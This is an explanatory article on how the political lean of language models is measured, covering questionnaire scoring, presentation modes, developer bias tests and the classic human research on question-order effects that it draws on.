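# Context and Question-Order Effects in Measuring the Political Bias of Language Models

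## How a language model's political lean is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what should come next, based on the text it has received so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. For several years, researchers have given language models political questionnaires and placed their answers on existing scales designed for people. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites several of these studies that placed widely used models on the libertarian left.

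A model's political lean is where its answers fall on a political scale under stated measurement conditions. The usual method is a single-prompt audit, in which the researcher asks each question in one wording, in a fresh conversation, with no information about who is asking. Survey researchers would hesitate to rely on one such questionnaire for a person, because they have known for decades that people answer the same question differently depending on what came before it, how the interviewer lists the options and who the interviewer is. If models behave similarly, a reported lean describes the model in one situation, and only experiments can show how far it applies to others.

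### An answer is a draw from a distribution

A prompt is the text that someone sends to a model. In a conversation, the user and the model take turns, and before each of the model's turns the software passes it the whole conversation so far. This text usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or the company that built the product. The model receives nothing else from the past, so if a chat product appears to remember a user from last week, the software has inserted notes about that user into the text. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take in at once.

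Context means all the text the model receives before it answers. A researcher can record, copy and alter this text, but cannot do the same with whatever a survey respondent has in mind.

The model does not compute an answer directly. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Engineers call this picking sampling. If x is the question, c the rest of the context and y an answer, then each answer is a draw from the distribution

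p(y | x, c),

the probability of y given x and c.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses among a model's possible answers. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 60 percent and "disagree" 40 percent, the software draws them in that proportion at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, it squares both probabilities, which become about 69 and 31 percent after rescaling. Near zero, it picks "agree" every time. An auditor who records one answer at temperature zero will therefore report the same result for this model as for one that gives "agree" a probability of 99 percent.

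Researchers can measure the distribution in several ways. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for giving questionnaires to language models that supports the main ones. Researchers can read the probabilities of the answer options directly from the model's output, if the provider exposes them. They can also instruct the model to reply with one of the options and repeat the question many times, or let it write freely and classify the text afterwards. These methods can give different results. Kreutner and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' multiple-choice answers differed strongly from their open-ended ones.

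### The questionnaires and their scoring

Many audits use the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire from a website of the same name. It has 62 statements in six thematic groups. The respondent answers each with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test then gives a score from −10 to 10 on each of two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

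Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, lay out the arithmetic, which they take from an earlier study of ChatGPT by Motoki and others. Each of the four possible answers to a statement carries a weight. Eighteen statements have weights on the economic axis, 43 on the social axis, and one counts toward neither. The researcher adds up the weights of the chosen answers on each axis and converts the two sums:

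economic score = economic sum / 8 + 0.38

social score = social sum / 19.5 + 2.41

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored −5.683 on the economic axis and −5.282 on the social axis in English, which correspond to sums of about −48.5 and −150. Because the scoring adds a constant on each axis, answers whose weights cancelled out exactly would score 0.38 on the economic axis and 2.41 on the social axis, the latter on the authoritarian side. "Left of center" on this test therefore means left of a point set by the scoring formula, not by data from a population of voters. The statements are also unevenly split between the two directions, which can skew the score of a respondent that tends to agree with whatever it is given.

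Bernardelle and colleagues, who use the test, concede that it reduces complex beliefs to two numbers and limits answers to a fixed set of replies. They argue that free-text answers would have taken too much computing time, since they collected more than 260 million responses.

The Political Typology quiz from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, gives a different kind of result. It sorts Americans into groups with similar combinations of views, nine in the 2021 edition, so a model that takes the quiz receives a group label. The label is easy to report, but it doesn't show how close the model came to being placed in another group.

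Pew also runs the American Trends Panel, a standing survey panel of US adults. Because Pew knows which party each panelist favors, a researcher can compare how Democrats and Republicans answered a given question and measure which party's distribution of answers is closer to the model's. This method doesn't use weights set by a test-maker. The researcher must choose a measure of distance, commonly the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of answers that must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps each must move along the answer scale.

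In a hypothetical example, a question has four ordered options, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". Democrats split 40, 40, 15 and 5 percent across them, Republicans split 10, 25, 35 and 30 percent, and the model answers "favor" every time. Matching the Democrats' distribution requires moving 40 percent of the model's answers one step up, 15 percent one step down and 5 percent two steps down, for a distance of 0.65. The distance to the Republicans' distribution is 1.05, so the model leans Democratic by 0.40 of a step. The researcher then averages these differences over the questionnaire.

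The model in the example is still far from the Democrats, because real Democrats disagree with one another and the model always gives the same answer. The difference between the two distances does not show this. For categorical answers, Kreutner and colleagues use total variation distance, which ignores the order of the options, so a shift from "favor" to "oppose" counts the same as a shift from "favor" to "strongly favor". Because both parties' opinions change, a model's measured lean can change from one Pew survey to the next even if its answers stay the same, while its Political Compass score would not change.

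### One question at a time, or all together

With any instrument, researchers must decide how much of the questionnaire to give the model at once. Kreutner and colleagues distinguish three presentation modes. In single-item presentation, each question starts a new conversation. In sequential presentation, the researcher asks one question per turn in a single conversation, so the earlier questions and the model's answers remain in the text. In battery presentation, the model receives all the questions in one prompt and answers them in one reply.

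The modes differ in what stands in the context when the model produces its answer to question number i. With c₀ for the instructions:

single-item: p(yᵢ | xᵢ, c₀)

sequential: p(yᵢ | xᵢ, c₀, x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

battery: p(yᵢ | c₀, x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The battery formula contains every question, including the last, xₙ. Later questions in a battery can influence earlier answers, as they can when a person leafs through a paper questionnaire before filling it in.

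The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Kreutner and colleagues took 16 questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had models answer them in the role of each of 7,530 real respondents. The figures below are for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They give calls and tokens for one simulated respondent, and running time for three runs over all 7,530.

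| Presentation mode | Calls to the model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-item | 16 | 4,288 | 288 | 3 h 22 min |
| Sequential | 16 | 8,216 | 288 | 9 h 29 min |
| Battery | 1 | 723 | 142 | 1 h 35 min |

The answers were ratings of various social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). For this model, battery presentation brought the simulated ratings of demographic subgroups about 8 percent closer to the real ones than single-item presentation, but accuracy for individual respondents hardly changed. Results varied among smaller models, and one of Google's small Gemma models did best with single items. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the battery as the default when prompts include long descriptions of a person, provided that researchers first check it against the other modes.

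That advice is sensible for someone who wants to imitate survey respondents cheaply. It suits a bias audit less well, because an auditor who follows it loses the guarantee, provided by presenting items one at a time, that no item affects the answer to another. Levy Yeyati and colleagues kept that guarantee when they gave the Political Compass to five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large) in English, Spanish and French, four times each, at a temperature of 0.5. They sent each statement in a separate call that contained only the instructions and the statement, and the model had to return a single digit. Of 3,720 planned calls, 3,711 gave a usable answer. Since no call contained any trace of another, an earlier answer could not prime a later one or create pressure to be consistent, and the order of the statements could not matter. This design removes the need to test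 for carryover between items.

Their results also show that context can still have a large effect when items are presented one at a time. GPT-3.5 had an economic score of −5.651 in English and −0.870 in French, while Qwen-2.5's score changed little, from −6.276 to −5.964. Four or five of the ten pairwise rankings of the models in English reversed in Spanish or French, depending on the language and the axis, although some of the reversals were between models that were almost tied in English. Even with no conversation history, the context included instructions, a response format and a language, and at least the language affected the scores.

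### Two complaints about the single-prompt score

Let ∅ stand for a context with no history and no user in it, only the instructions that the auditor cannot do without. A single-prompt audit estimates p(y | x, ∅). People who use these models meet p(y | x, c), for a great many different c. One user asks about rent control after forty minutes of talk about a landlord. Another has pasted in a newspaper column, and a third is using a bank's customer-service assistant with the bank's system prompt in front. If w(c) is the share of political questions that arrive in context c, the distribution of answers that users as a whole receive is

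Σ w(c) · p(y | x, c), summed over all contexts c.

The audit measures this correctly if context makes no difference or if its effects happen to cancel. If they cancel, the average may not match any user's experience. For example, a model that leans left for half its users and equally far right for the other half has an average lean of zero.

Critics of political audits make two complaints that are easily confused. One is that the score is unreliable, because repeating the measurement under what should be the same conditions gives a different number. The other is that even a reliable score may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. Similarly, a laboratory can precisely reproduce a car's fuel-consumption figures on a test bench, but those figures can still mislead anyone who drives in a city.

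Levy Yeyati and colleagues test the reliability of their results in two ways. First, they recompute each difference between languages separately for each of the four runs. The largest standard deviation is 1.09 compass units, which is small compared with GPT-3.5's French shift of 4.78. Second, they resample the statements at random 10,000 times to see whether a result depends on a few items. In this test, the size of the French shift is less certain but its direction is not, with a 95 percent interval from 1.94 to 7.94 based on only 18 economic statements.

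More runs and more statements would narrow such intervals, but they would not address the other complaint. Testing whether the score holds outside fresh conversations requires a change of context. Critics sometimes forget that a shift in a model's answers after a political conversation does not show that the original score was badly measured. The score may have been exact for the conditions under which the auditor obtained it.

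Some researchers go further and doubt that models have a political lean independent of context. Bernardelle and colleagues treat ideology in a model as "a context-dependent behavioral outcome". Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, argues that audits should measure the policy that determines whether a system answers and what position it takes, given the topic and the information it has about the user. Timoneda describes current audits as measuring how systems respond to an average user. More precisely, they measure how systems respond when the context reveals nothing about the user, which may differ from the average response across users.

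### How developers test their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic have each built a test from free-text requests, and neither test places a model on a political scale. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, October 2025) objects to the Political Compass because multiple-choice questions cover only a small part of everyday use. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged version from each side. On immigration, the neutral prompt asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative prompt refers to an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use its military.

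A second model, GPT-5 thinking, then grades each reply for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, one-sided coverage and unjustified refusal. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models scored 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o) at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Replies to neutral and mildly slanted prompts were close to objective by this standard. Charged prompts produced moderate bias, and liberal ones had a larger effect than conservative ones.

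OpenAI also ran the grader on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all responses show signs of political bias. Of the figures in these tests, this one is closest to an average over the contexts that users actually create. But the percentage is of all responses, including recipes and computer code, and OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely users send politically slanted questions. The figure is therefore a very poor measure of how often answers to political questions are biased.

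Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares how a model treats requests from opposing political sides. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and the two prompts in a pair make the same kind of request from opposite sides, for instance about Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. A grader model checks whether both replies show similar depth and quality, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused. On the first measure, which Anthropic calls even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The usual grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which graded its own replies as well as those of competitors' models. When GPT-5 graded a subsample, the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time.

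A model can score high here and still show a pronounced lean on the Political Compass. It can write equally good essays for both sides of a question, yet choose the same side every time an auditor forces it to pick one.

Anthropic lists as a limitation that its test evaluates one response to one short prompt. Timoneda likewise notes that both companies' tests are single-turn and vary the slant of the prompt without giving any information about the user. In the notation above, they vary x and hold c fixed. The system prompt is a partial exception. Anthropic found that it can appreciably change how even-handed a model is, and its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports results with and without it on the same 1,350 pairs as before. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent on even-handedness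 and refused 2.1 percent of the political prompts, compared with 94.9 and 5.1 percent for its predecessor, Mythos 5.

The system prompt is the only part of the context that Anthropic varies in this political test, though other tests in the same card use longer conversations. In the multi-turn tests of harmful requests, policy experts specify a user persona with objectives and tactics, and a Claude model writes that user's turns. Anthropic's tests on election integrity, which cover misuse such as deceptive calls about polling places, have both single-turn and multi-turn versions. Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67 percent of the single harmful requests and behaved appropriately throughout 90 percent (±5 points) of the longer conversations. The test cases and grading differ, so this gap does not measure the effect of context. The existing multi-turn tests do suggest that a multi-turn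 test of even-handedness would need little new infrastructure.

The US government has made the absence of bias a policy goal. When the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, it declared that AI systems "must be free from ideological bias", a statement quoted by Bernardelle and colleagues. An official checking whether a model meets this standard would have to choose a test, a threshold and a context, because the statement specifies none of them. A model could pass all of Anthropic's paired prompts in a fresh conversation but answer quite differently after a user had spent ten turns arguing that one party had ruined the country.

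## Why earlier questions change later answers in human surveys

Survey researchers use split-ballot experiments to measure context effects in people. They divide a sample at random, give each part a different version of the questionnaire and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, any difference in answers beyond sampling error comes from the questionnaire. When the versions differ only in question order, the difference in answers is a question-order effect.

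Gallup, an American polling company, ran such an experiment in September 1997, and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives the results. Half the respondents said whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then answered the same question about Vice President Al Gore. The other half answered in the opposite order. Clinton's rating was 50 percent when his question came first and 57 percent when it came second. Gore's was 68 percent when first and 60 percent when second. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points in first position but only 3 points in second position. (The poll also illustrates the QQ equality, a regularity under which the two answers disagree about equally often in either order.)

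Respondents who were asked about Clinton first put Gore 10 points ahead, 60 to 50, and those who were asked about Gore first put him 11 points ahead, 68 to 57, so a pollster who had used only one order would have noticed nothing odd. The 18-point gap appears only when people judge each man before the other has come up, as a language model does under single-item presentation. A vice president's reputation depends partly on whom he serves, so a voter who rates Gore lower after thinking about Clinton isn't obviously making a mistake, and the first-position figures aren't necessarily truer than the others.

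An answer shows assimilation when it moves toward what the earlier material suggests, and contrast when it moves away. Clinton's rating rose after a question about the better-regarded Gore, and Gore's fell after a question about Clinton, so both ratings show assimilation. Pollsters also classify order effects by comparing the percentages for a pair of questions when each is asked first and when each is asked second. The Clinton–Gore pattern is a consistency effect, because the two ratings are closer together when each question is asked second. In a contrast effect, they are further apart. *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects* (Moore, 2002) added the additive effect, where both percentages are higher when the questions are asked second, and the subtractive effect, where both are lower. These types describe results, but two effects of the same type can have quite different causes.

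### Four steps from question to answer

In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) assume that an attitude is a network of beliefs, feelings and memories held in long-term memory. Respondents answer a question about it in four steps. They work out what the question is about, retrieve some of their beliefs, combine these into a judgment, and fit the judgment to one of the available answers.

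Few people in a survey interview have the time or interest to recall everything they believe about a subject. They recall a sample that overrepresents whatever comes to mind most easily, so their answers can vary even when their attitudes are stable. Someone who has held the same ten beliefs about welfare for years may think of three of them on Monday and a different three on Tuesday.

One simple rule for combining the beliefs is a weighted average. If sᵢ is how favorable belief i is and wᵢ is the weight that the respondent gives it, then

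judgment = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over the beliefs retrieved.

An earlier question can change which beliefs a respondent adds up to form an opinion, how much weight each belief gets, or what the respondent compares the beliefs with when judging how favorable they are. It can also change how the respondent interprets the later question before adding up those beliefs, and how they choose an answer afterward.

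Earlier questions affect understanding most when the issue is obscure. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, a little-known bill before the US Congress. When a block of questions about inflation came immediately before it, 27.5 percent favored the bill, compared with 12.5 percent after neutral questions. "Don't know" answers made up 55 percent of responses after the inflation block and 62.5 percent after the neutral questions. Respondents had apparently concluded from the inflation questions that the bill was meant to fight inflation. When the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire, only 8.8 percent favored the bill, presumably because nothing then suggested a connection. In a repeat with another unfamiliar issue, wording that explained the issue removed the effect.

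Earlier questions can change answers about abortion even though respondents already know what it is. Tourangeau and Rasinski found that support for legal abortion was higher after four questions on women's rights than after four on traditional values, and that support in a group given neutral questions fell in between. They attribute this to priming, in which earlier material makes some considerations more likely to be used in a later judgment. Thinking about women's rights makes related beliefs easier to retrieve, including the belief that abortion is the woman's choice. This account predicts that the effect should occur among people with mixed views, because committed supporters of legal abortion retrieve supporting beliefs without help and committed opponents have none to retrieve.

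In this experiment, the earlier questions affected answers about abortion most when other questions came in between, the reverse of the Monetary Control Bill result. The difference makes sense if the two effects arise at different steps. A block of related questions helps a puzzled respondent guess what an obscure question is about. Respondents who already understand the question can see the block as an attempt to steer them, and some then discount whatever it brought to mind. Tourangeau and Rasinski saw this when support for welfare spending fell after a block of questions on the government's duty to provide services such as hospitals and roads.

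At the judgment step, an earlier question can introduce a rule that respondents would not otherwise have applied. In the best-known case, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley tested two questions about journalists in 1948. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) report in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* that 37 percent of Americans would let communist reporters into the United States to send news home, but 73 percent would do so if they had first answered whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who later repeated the experiment, attributed the difference to a norm of even-handedness. Americans who have just said that a communist country should admit their reporters find it awkward to refuse communist reporters the same access. When the question about communist reporters comes first, they answer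 according to what they think of communism.

A 1947 Gallup experiment shows the fairness norm both raising and lowering support. Gallup asked whether labor unions, and whether businesses, should be allowed to spend money to help elect or defeat candidates. Unions had 23.2 percent support when the question about them came first and 16.3 percent when it came second, while businesses had 13.3 percent when first and 23.6 percent when second. If every respondent had given the second group the same answer as the first, support in second position would have been 13.3 percent for unions and 23.2 percent for businesses, which is close to the actual results. In the Clinton–Gore poll, full copying would have given Clinton 68 percent and Gore 50, but each rating moved less than half that far. This difference is what one would expect if fairness caused the 1947 effect, since fairness is a reason to give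 two rivals the same rights but no reason to think two politicians equally honest.

In the last step, respondents translate their judgment into one of the available answers, and they may edit that answer before giving it. An extreme earlier item can change what they take "very good" or "strongly agree" to mean. Some respondents edit their answers to be consistent with what they have already said, and others do so to avoid looking extreme. For example, a person with moderate views who has supported legal abortion in several yes-or-no questions in a row may oppose it in the next to show the interviewer that they are not a partisan.

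Several of these processes predict the same shift, so Tourangeau and Rasinski suggest ways to tell them apart. Earlier questions should affect how respondents understand a later one when the issue is unfamiliar, and should create pressure to be consistent when it is familiar. Scattering the earlier questions can strengthen priming but should weaken the pressure to be consistent. That pressure also depends on how the respondent answered the earlier questions, whereas priming depends at least partly on whether those questions were asked.

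The account is much better at explaining effects after the fact than at predicting them, because it allows both assimilation and contrast at each of the four steps. Tourangeau and Rasinski acknowledge this. On whether respondents will use or reject a belief that an earlier question brought to mind, they write that "the answer must be that it depends". Some experimenters who repeated classic studies found no effect or the opposite effect.

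### What decides between assimilation and contrast

The social psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless have a narrower theory about the direction of the effect, called the inclusion/exclusion model. In *Mental Construal Processes*, Schwarz and Bless (2007) argue that any evaluation requires a mental picture of the thing being judged (the target) and another of a standard to compare it with. People form both on the spot from whatever comes to mind. If they include information in their picture of the target, their judgment moves toward that information, which is called assimilation. If they exclude it from the target and use it for the standard instead, their judgment moves away from it, which is called contrast.

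In their main experiment, Schwarz and Bless asked German participants to think about a politician who had been involved in a scandal. This lowered participants' trust in politicians in general but raised their trust in each individual politician they were asked about. People include the disgraced politician when they judge politicians as a group, but when they judge another politician, they compare the two, and the other one looks rather honest. Schwarz and Bless think this also helps explain why Americans distrust Congress but trust their own representative.

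In the model, people include information in their picture of the target only if it passes three tests. They ask, usually without noticing, whether it came to mind for an irrelevant reason, whether it is a feature of the target, and whether using it would be appropriate in the conversation. They leave out information that fails any of these tests and may use it as a standard of comparison.

Survey questions usually pass the first test because respondents assume that neighboring questions are related, and the thoughts a question prompts feel like their own. The second test depends on how people define a category, which a few words can change. In one study, new university students recalled a good or bad event from the past two years and then rated their current life. Those who recalled a good event gave higher ratings. For other students, the instructions added that those two years were "before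 you came to the university", and recalling a good event then lowered the ratings because students treated it as part of an earlier life and compared their present life with it.

Schwarz and Bless illustrate the third test with part-whole questions, where a specific question precedes a general one that covers it. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991), following a similar study by Strack, Martin and Schwarz in 1988, asked people how satisfied they were with their marriage and with their life as a whole. The correlation between the answers was 0.32 when the life question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question came first. With marriage in mind, people gave it more weight in judging their lives. In another version, an introduction presented the two questions together as covering two areas of life that matter for well-being, and the correlation fell to 0.18. People normally avoid telling a listener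 the same thing twice, so these respondents seem to have taken the general question as asking about everything except their marriage. When the researchers explicitly asked people to leave their marriage out of the general answer, the correlation was 0.20.

These numbers appear in many accounts of context effects, but the central result did not replicate. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the experiment as part of a large replication project, and an entry in a replication database, FORRT's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, gives the outcome. It uses a measure called q, the difference between two correlations after each has been converted by the formula

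z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

For the original correlations, q was 0.81 − 0.33 = 0.48. In the replication, it was −0.07, with a 95 percent interval from −0.12 to −0.02. The replication effect was close to zero and, if anything, in the opposite direction. The experiment with the joint introduction comes from the same 1991 study, so it deserves less confidence.

Other evidence still supports part-whole effects. *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* describes a split-ballot telephone survey of 913 adults in Oregon and 786 in Idaho, whose answers about their state's economy changed when a question about the local economy came first. Haberstroh and colleagues (2002) asked students about their academic and life satisfaction. Asking the academic question first raised the correlation between the two answers from 0.53 to 0.78 among German students but lowered it from 0.50 to 0.36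 among Chinese students. Schwarz and Bless attribute this difference to the Chinese students' stronger habit of attending to what a listener already knows. Because the effect reversed between the two groups, pollsters cannot correct for it with a standard adjustment.

The model also makes a prediction about size. If a respondent's picture of the target contains n equally weighted pieces of information that average to m, adding one more piece with value s changes the average by

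(s − m) / (n + 1).

So the effect should grow as the added information becomes more extreme and shrink as the respondent has more other information to consider. Bless and colleagues (2000) found that thinking about a scandal-ridden politician reduced trust in politicians in general less when respondents also thought of trustworthy ones. In an election study, Simmons, Bickart and Lynch (1993) found that earlier questions had less influence on political answers as election day approached, perhaps because the campaign had given voters more information to draw on.

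A pair of abortion questions that Schuman and Presser tested in 1979 is one of the harder cases for any theory that predicts which way question order shifts answers. One question asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion, and the other asked the same about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. When the question about the married woman came first, 60.7 percent said yes to it, compared with 48.1 percent when it came second. Answers to the birth-defect question hardly depended on the order (84 percent said yes when it came first and 83 percent when it came second).

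There are two explanations, and both fit the inclusion/exclusion model. Under the subtraction explanation, respondents who have already answered about birth defects take the general question to be about women with some other reason. Under the comparison explanation, not wanting another child seems like a weak reason next to one as serious as a birth defect. Bishop, Oldendick and Tuchfarber (1985) tested the subtraction explanation by asking respondents why they answered the question about the married woman as they did. Nobody mentioned birth defects, which counts against subtraction, although people may not be able to report everything that affected how they read a question.

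The Clinton–Gore poll is also a problem for the model. Gore is no more part of Clinton than one German politician is part of another, so the scandal experiment suggests the poll should show contrast, but it shows assimilation. Schwarz and Bless can explain this because they hold that a shared category blurs the boundary between two people, and Clinton and Gore ran on the same ticket and served in the same administration. But someone who had seen only the questionnaire could have argued for either result. The model is much more useful when an experimenter sets the category boundary directly, as with the university students, than when the boundary has to be guessed.

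### Priming by political news

Material other than earlier questions can also affect answers. Iyengar, Kinder, Peters and Krosnick (1984) had people watch about 40 minutes of recorded television news with varying amounts of coverage of the energy crisis. The viewers then rated President Carter's handling of energy policy and his performance overall. The two ratings were more closely correlated among those who had seen more energy stories. Tourangeau and Rasinski point out that this could happen at either of two steps: the news may have made viewers think of energy when they otherwise wouldn't have, or it may have made them give energy more weight.

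In their 1987 book *News That Matters*, Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder argued that television news, by choosing which issues to cover, influences the standards people use to judge a president. If they are right, the news can change support for a president without changing anyone's views on policy.

The political scientist Gabriel Lenz objected that the correlation between issue views and support for a politician can also grow because voters adopt the views of politicians they already support. For example, some voters may have always liked a candidate but have no firm opinion on public pensions. When pensions become a major campaign topic, these voters learn the candidate's position and adopt it. A survey at the end of the campaign will then find a stronger correlation between pension opinions and candidate choice, just as if the voters had begun to judge candidates by their pension policies.

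Only repeated interviews with the same people can distinguish priming from voters following a politician. If the campaign primed voters, the opinions they held on pensions beforehand should predict whom they support better after the campaign than before it. If voters are following a politician, their earlier choice of politician should predict how their opinion on pensions changes. Lenz reanalyzed such surveys in a 2009 article and in the 2012 book *Follow the Leader?*, and found that much apparent priming was people adopting the view of a politician or party they already favored.

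This is a serious problem for claims about campaigns and news coverage, but it matters less for question order. Respondents in a split-ballot experiment have a few seconds between questions, and a question about whether Al Gore is honest gives them no information about his policy positions, so they can't adopt them from it. Lenz's alternative applies fully when a question states a politician's position before asking for an opinion.

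### How well the effects replicate, and how large they are

Stark and colleagues repeated two of the classic experiments between 2013 and 2015, using 14 random population samples from 12 countries, with 25,640 respondents in total. They also predicted where the effects would not appear. The norm of even-handedness can change answers only if people favor one side to begin with, so it should have no effect where people think equally well (or badly) of political spending by unions and by businesses.

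In the United States, support for business contributions rose by 5.1 points when that question came second, and support for union contributions fell by 5.6 points. The original changes in 1947 were 10.3 and 6.9 points. In Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, where people also preferred union contributions, support for business contributions rose by between 4 and 6 points when that question came second. Danish and Taiwanese respondents preferred business contributions, and their support for union contributions rose by about 5 points. German, Norwegian and Swedish respondents had no clear preference, and the order made no significant difference. Iceland was the one exception, because people there preferred business contributions but the order did not affect their support for union contributions.

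A theory that correctly predicts where an effect will be absent and where it will reverse is better supported than one shown to work only in the country where researchers discovered the effect. In the abortion experiment, by contrast, the effect appeared nearly everywhere, including in places where neither explanation predicts it. The table gives the percentage of respondents who would allow an abortion.

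| Sample | Birth defect, asked first | No more children, asked first | No more children, asked second | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1979 (original) | 84.0 | 60.7 | 48.1 | −12.6 |
| United States, Gallup | 72.9 | 65.0 | 54.8 | −10.2 |
| United States, TESS | 69.2 | 56.3 | 50.8 | −5.5 |
| Canada | 88.0 | 80.1 | 72.1 | −8.0 |
| Netherlands | 91.4 | 72.7 | 60.8 | −11.9 |
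| United Kingdom | 89.4 | 76.8 | 64.1 | −12.7 |
| Iceland | 95.1 | 86.2 | 75.8 | −10.4 |
| Germany, German Internet Panel | 91.5 | 80.2 | 59.6 | −20.6 |
| Germany, GESIS | 89.4 | 77.7 | 56.9 | −20.8 |
| Portugal | 88.4 | 66.4 | 52.0 | −14.4 |
| Taiwan | 94.0 | 77.3 | 66.3 | −11.0 |
| Japan | 67.0 | 41.2 | 42.9 | +1.7 |
| Denmark | 91.4 | 91.5 | 81.6 | −9.9 |
| Norway | 85.9 | 85.9 | 75.2 | −10.7 |
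| Sweden | 95.3 | 93.4 | 90.0 | −3.4 |

Both explanations require people to find a birth defect the more compelling reason for an abortion. In Denmark, Norway and Sweden, the two reasons received about equal support when each was asked about first, yet asking about the birth defect first still lowered support for the married woman. Across countries, the difference in support for the two reasons was unrelated to the size of the order effect. Stark and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no answers may be too coarse to show which reason people find more compelling, just as a person who calls two stones "heavy" may still notice that one weighs more. The contrast explanation could then still be right, but nobody has yet shown that it is. The effect was absent in Japan, which was the only country to use face-to-face interviews alone and whose translation asked whether an abortion would be "OK" instead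 of whether it should be legal.

The reporters experiment has replicated less consistently. In a 2014 project, Klein and others ran it on 36 samples, with North Korea or another country in place of the communist bloc. The effect was clear when they pooled all the samples, but only 36 percent of the individual samples showed a significant effect in the expected direction. Stark and colleagues object that 28 of the 36 samples had fewer than 150 people. With 75 people per version and support near one half, a difference of 10 points is about 1.2 standard errors, so most experiments of that size would not find a significant effect.

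In the contributions experiment, Stark and colleagues found little evidence that the effect of question order depends on education. Two of their 44 tests for a difference were significant, about as many as chance would produce. Some researchers had expected educated respondents to think of fairness without prompting, and Tourangeau and Rasinski argued that people who know and care about an issue should be harder to influence. Schooling is only a rough measure of how much someone knows about an issue, however.

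The classic experiments overstate the size of a typical effect, because textbook examples tend to be the striking ones. The 36-point change of 1948 is extreme even among the classics, and Schuman and Presser found a considerably smaller change when they repeated the experiment in 1980. In the replications, the contributions effect is around 5 points where it occurs, and the median change in the 14 new abortion samples is about 10 points. Researchers chose these question pairs because they expected an effect. Stark and colleagues note that question-order effects in general seem to be relatively rare and mostly involve adjacent questions on the same or very similar topics. For two arbitrary questions in a long survey, the best guess is therefore an effect near zero.

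Even a large order effect can leave comparisons between groups unchanged. Schuman and Presser proposed that changing the order or form of a question alters how many people agree with it but not how the answers relate to other variables, such as age. Stark and colleagues tested a version of this idea by comparing countries' results under the two orders. The correlations between the two orders were 0.91 to 0.99 for the four questions, so countries with high support in one order also had high support in the other. Comparing countries still requires giving them all the same order, and even then individual comparisons can change. When the question about the married woman came first, support was 76.8 percent in Britain and 77.7 percent in the German GESIS sample. When it came second, Britain was 7 points ahead. Comparing British answers from the first order with German answers from the second would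 show a 20-point difference.

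## What happens when a model answers questions in sequence

Order effects are easier to study in models than in people because a researcher can delete or move an earlier question, or change the model's answer to it, and then ask the next question again. Several research teams have run such experiments since 2023. Most used personality tests or questions about everyday habits, so their results apply to political lean only by analogy.

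### One conversation instead of many

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a personality test of 120 short statements, such as "Love to daydream". For each statement, the model chose one of five answers, from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". The researchers averaged the answers for each trait to score the model on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They compared presenting each statement in its own conversation with presenting all the statements in sequence in a single conversation.

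To test the effect of order, the researchers arranged the statements within a single conversation in three ways: at random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the five traits. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo had nearly the same trait scores in all three orders. The scores of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B (a small open model) changed considerably, especially when the statements were grouped by trait. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because at temperature zero these two models gave identical answers whenever the researchers repeated the test unchanged. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

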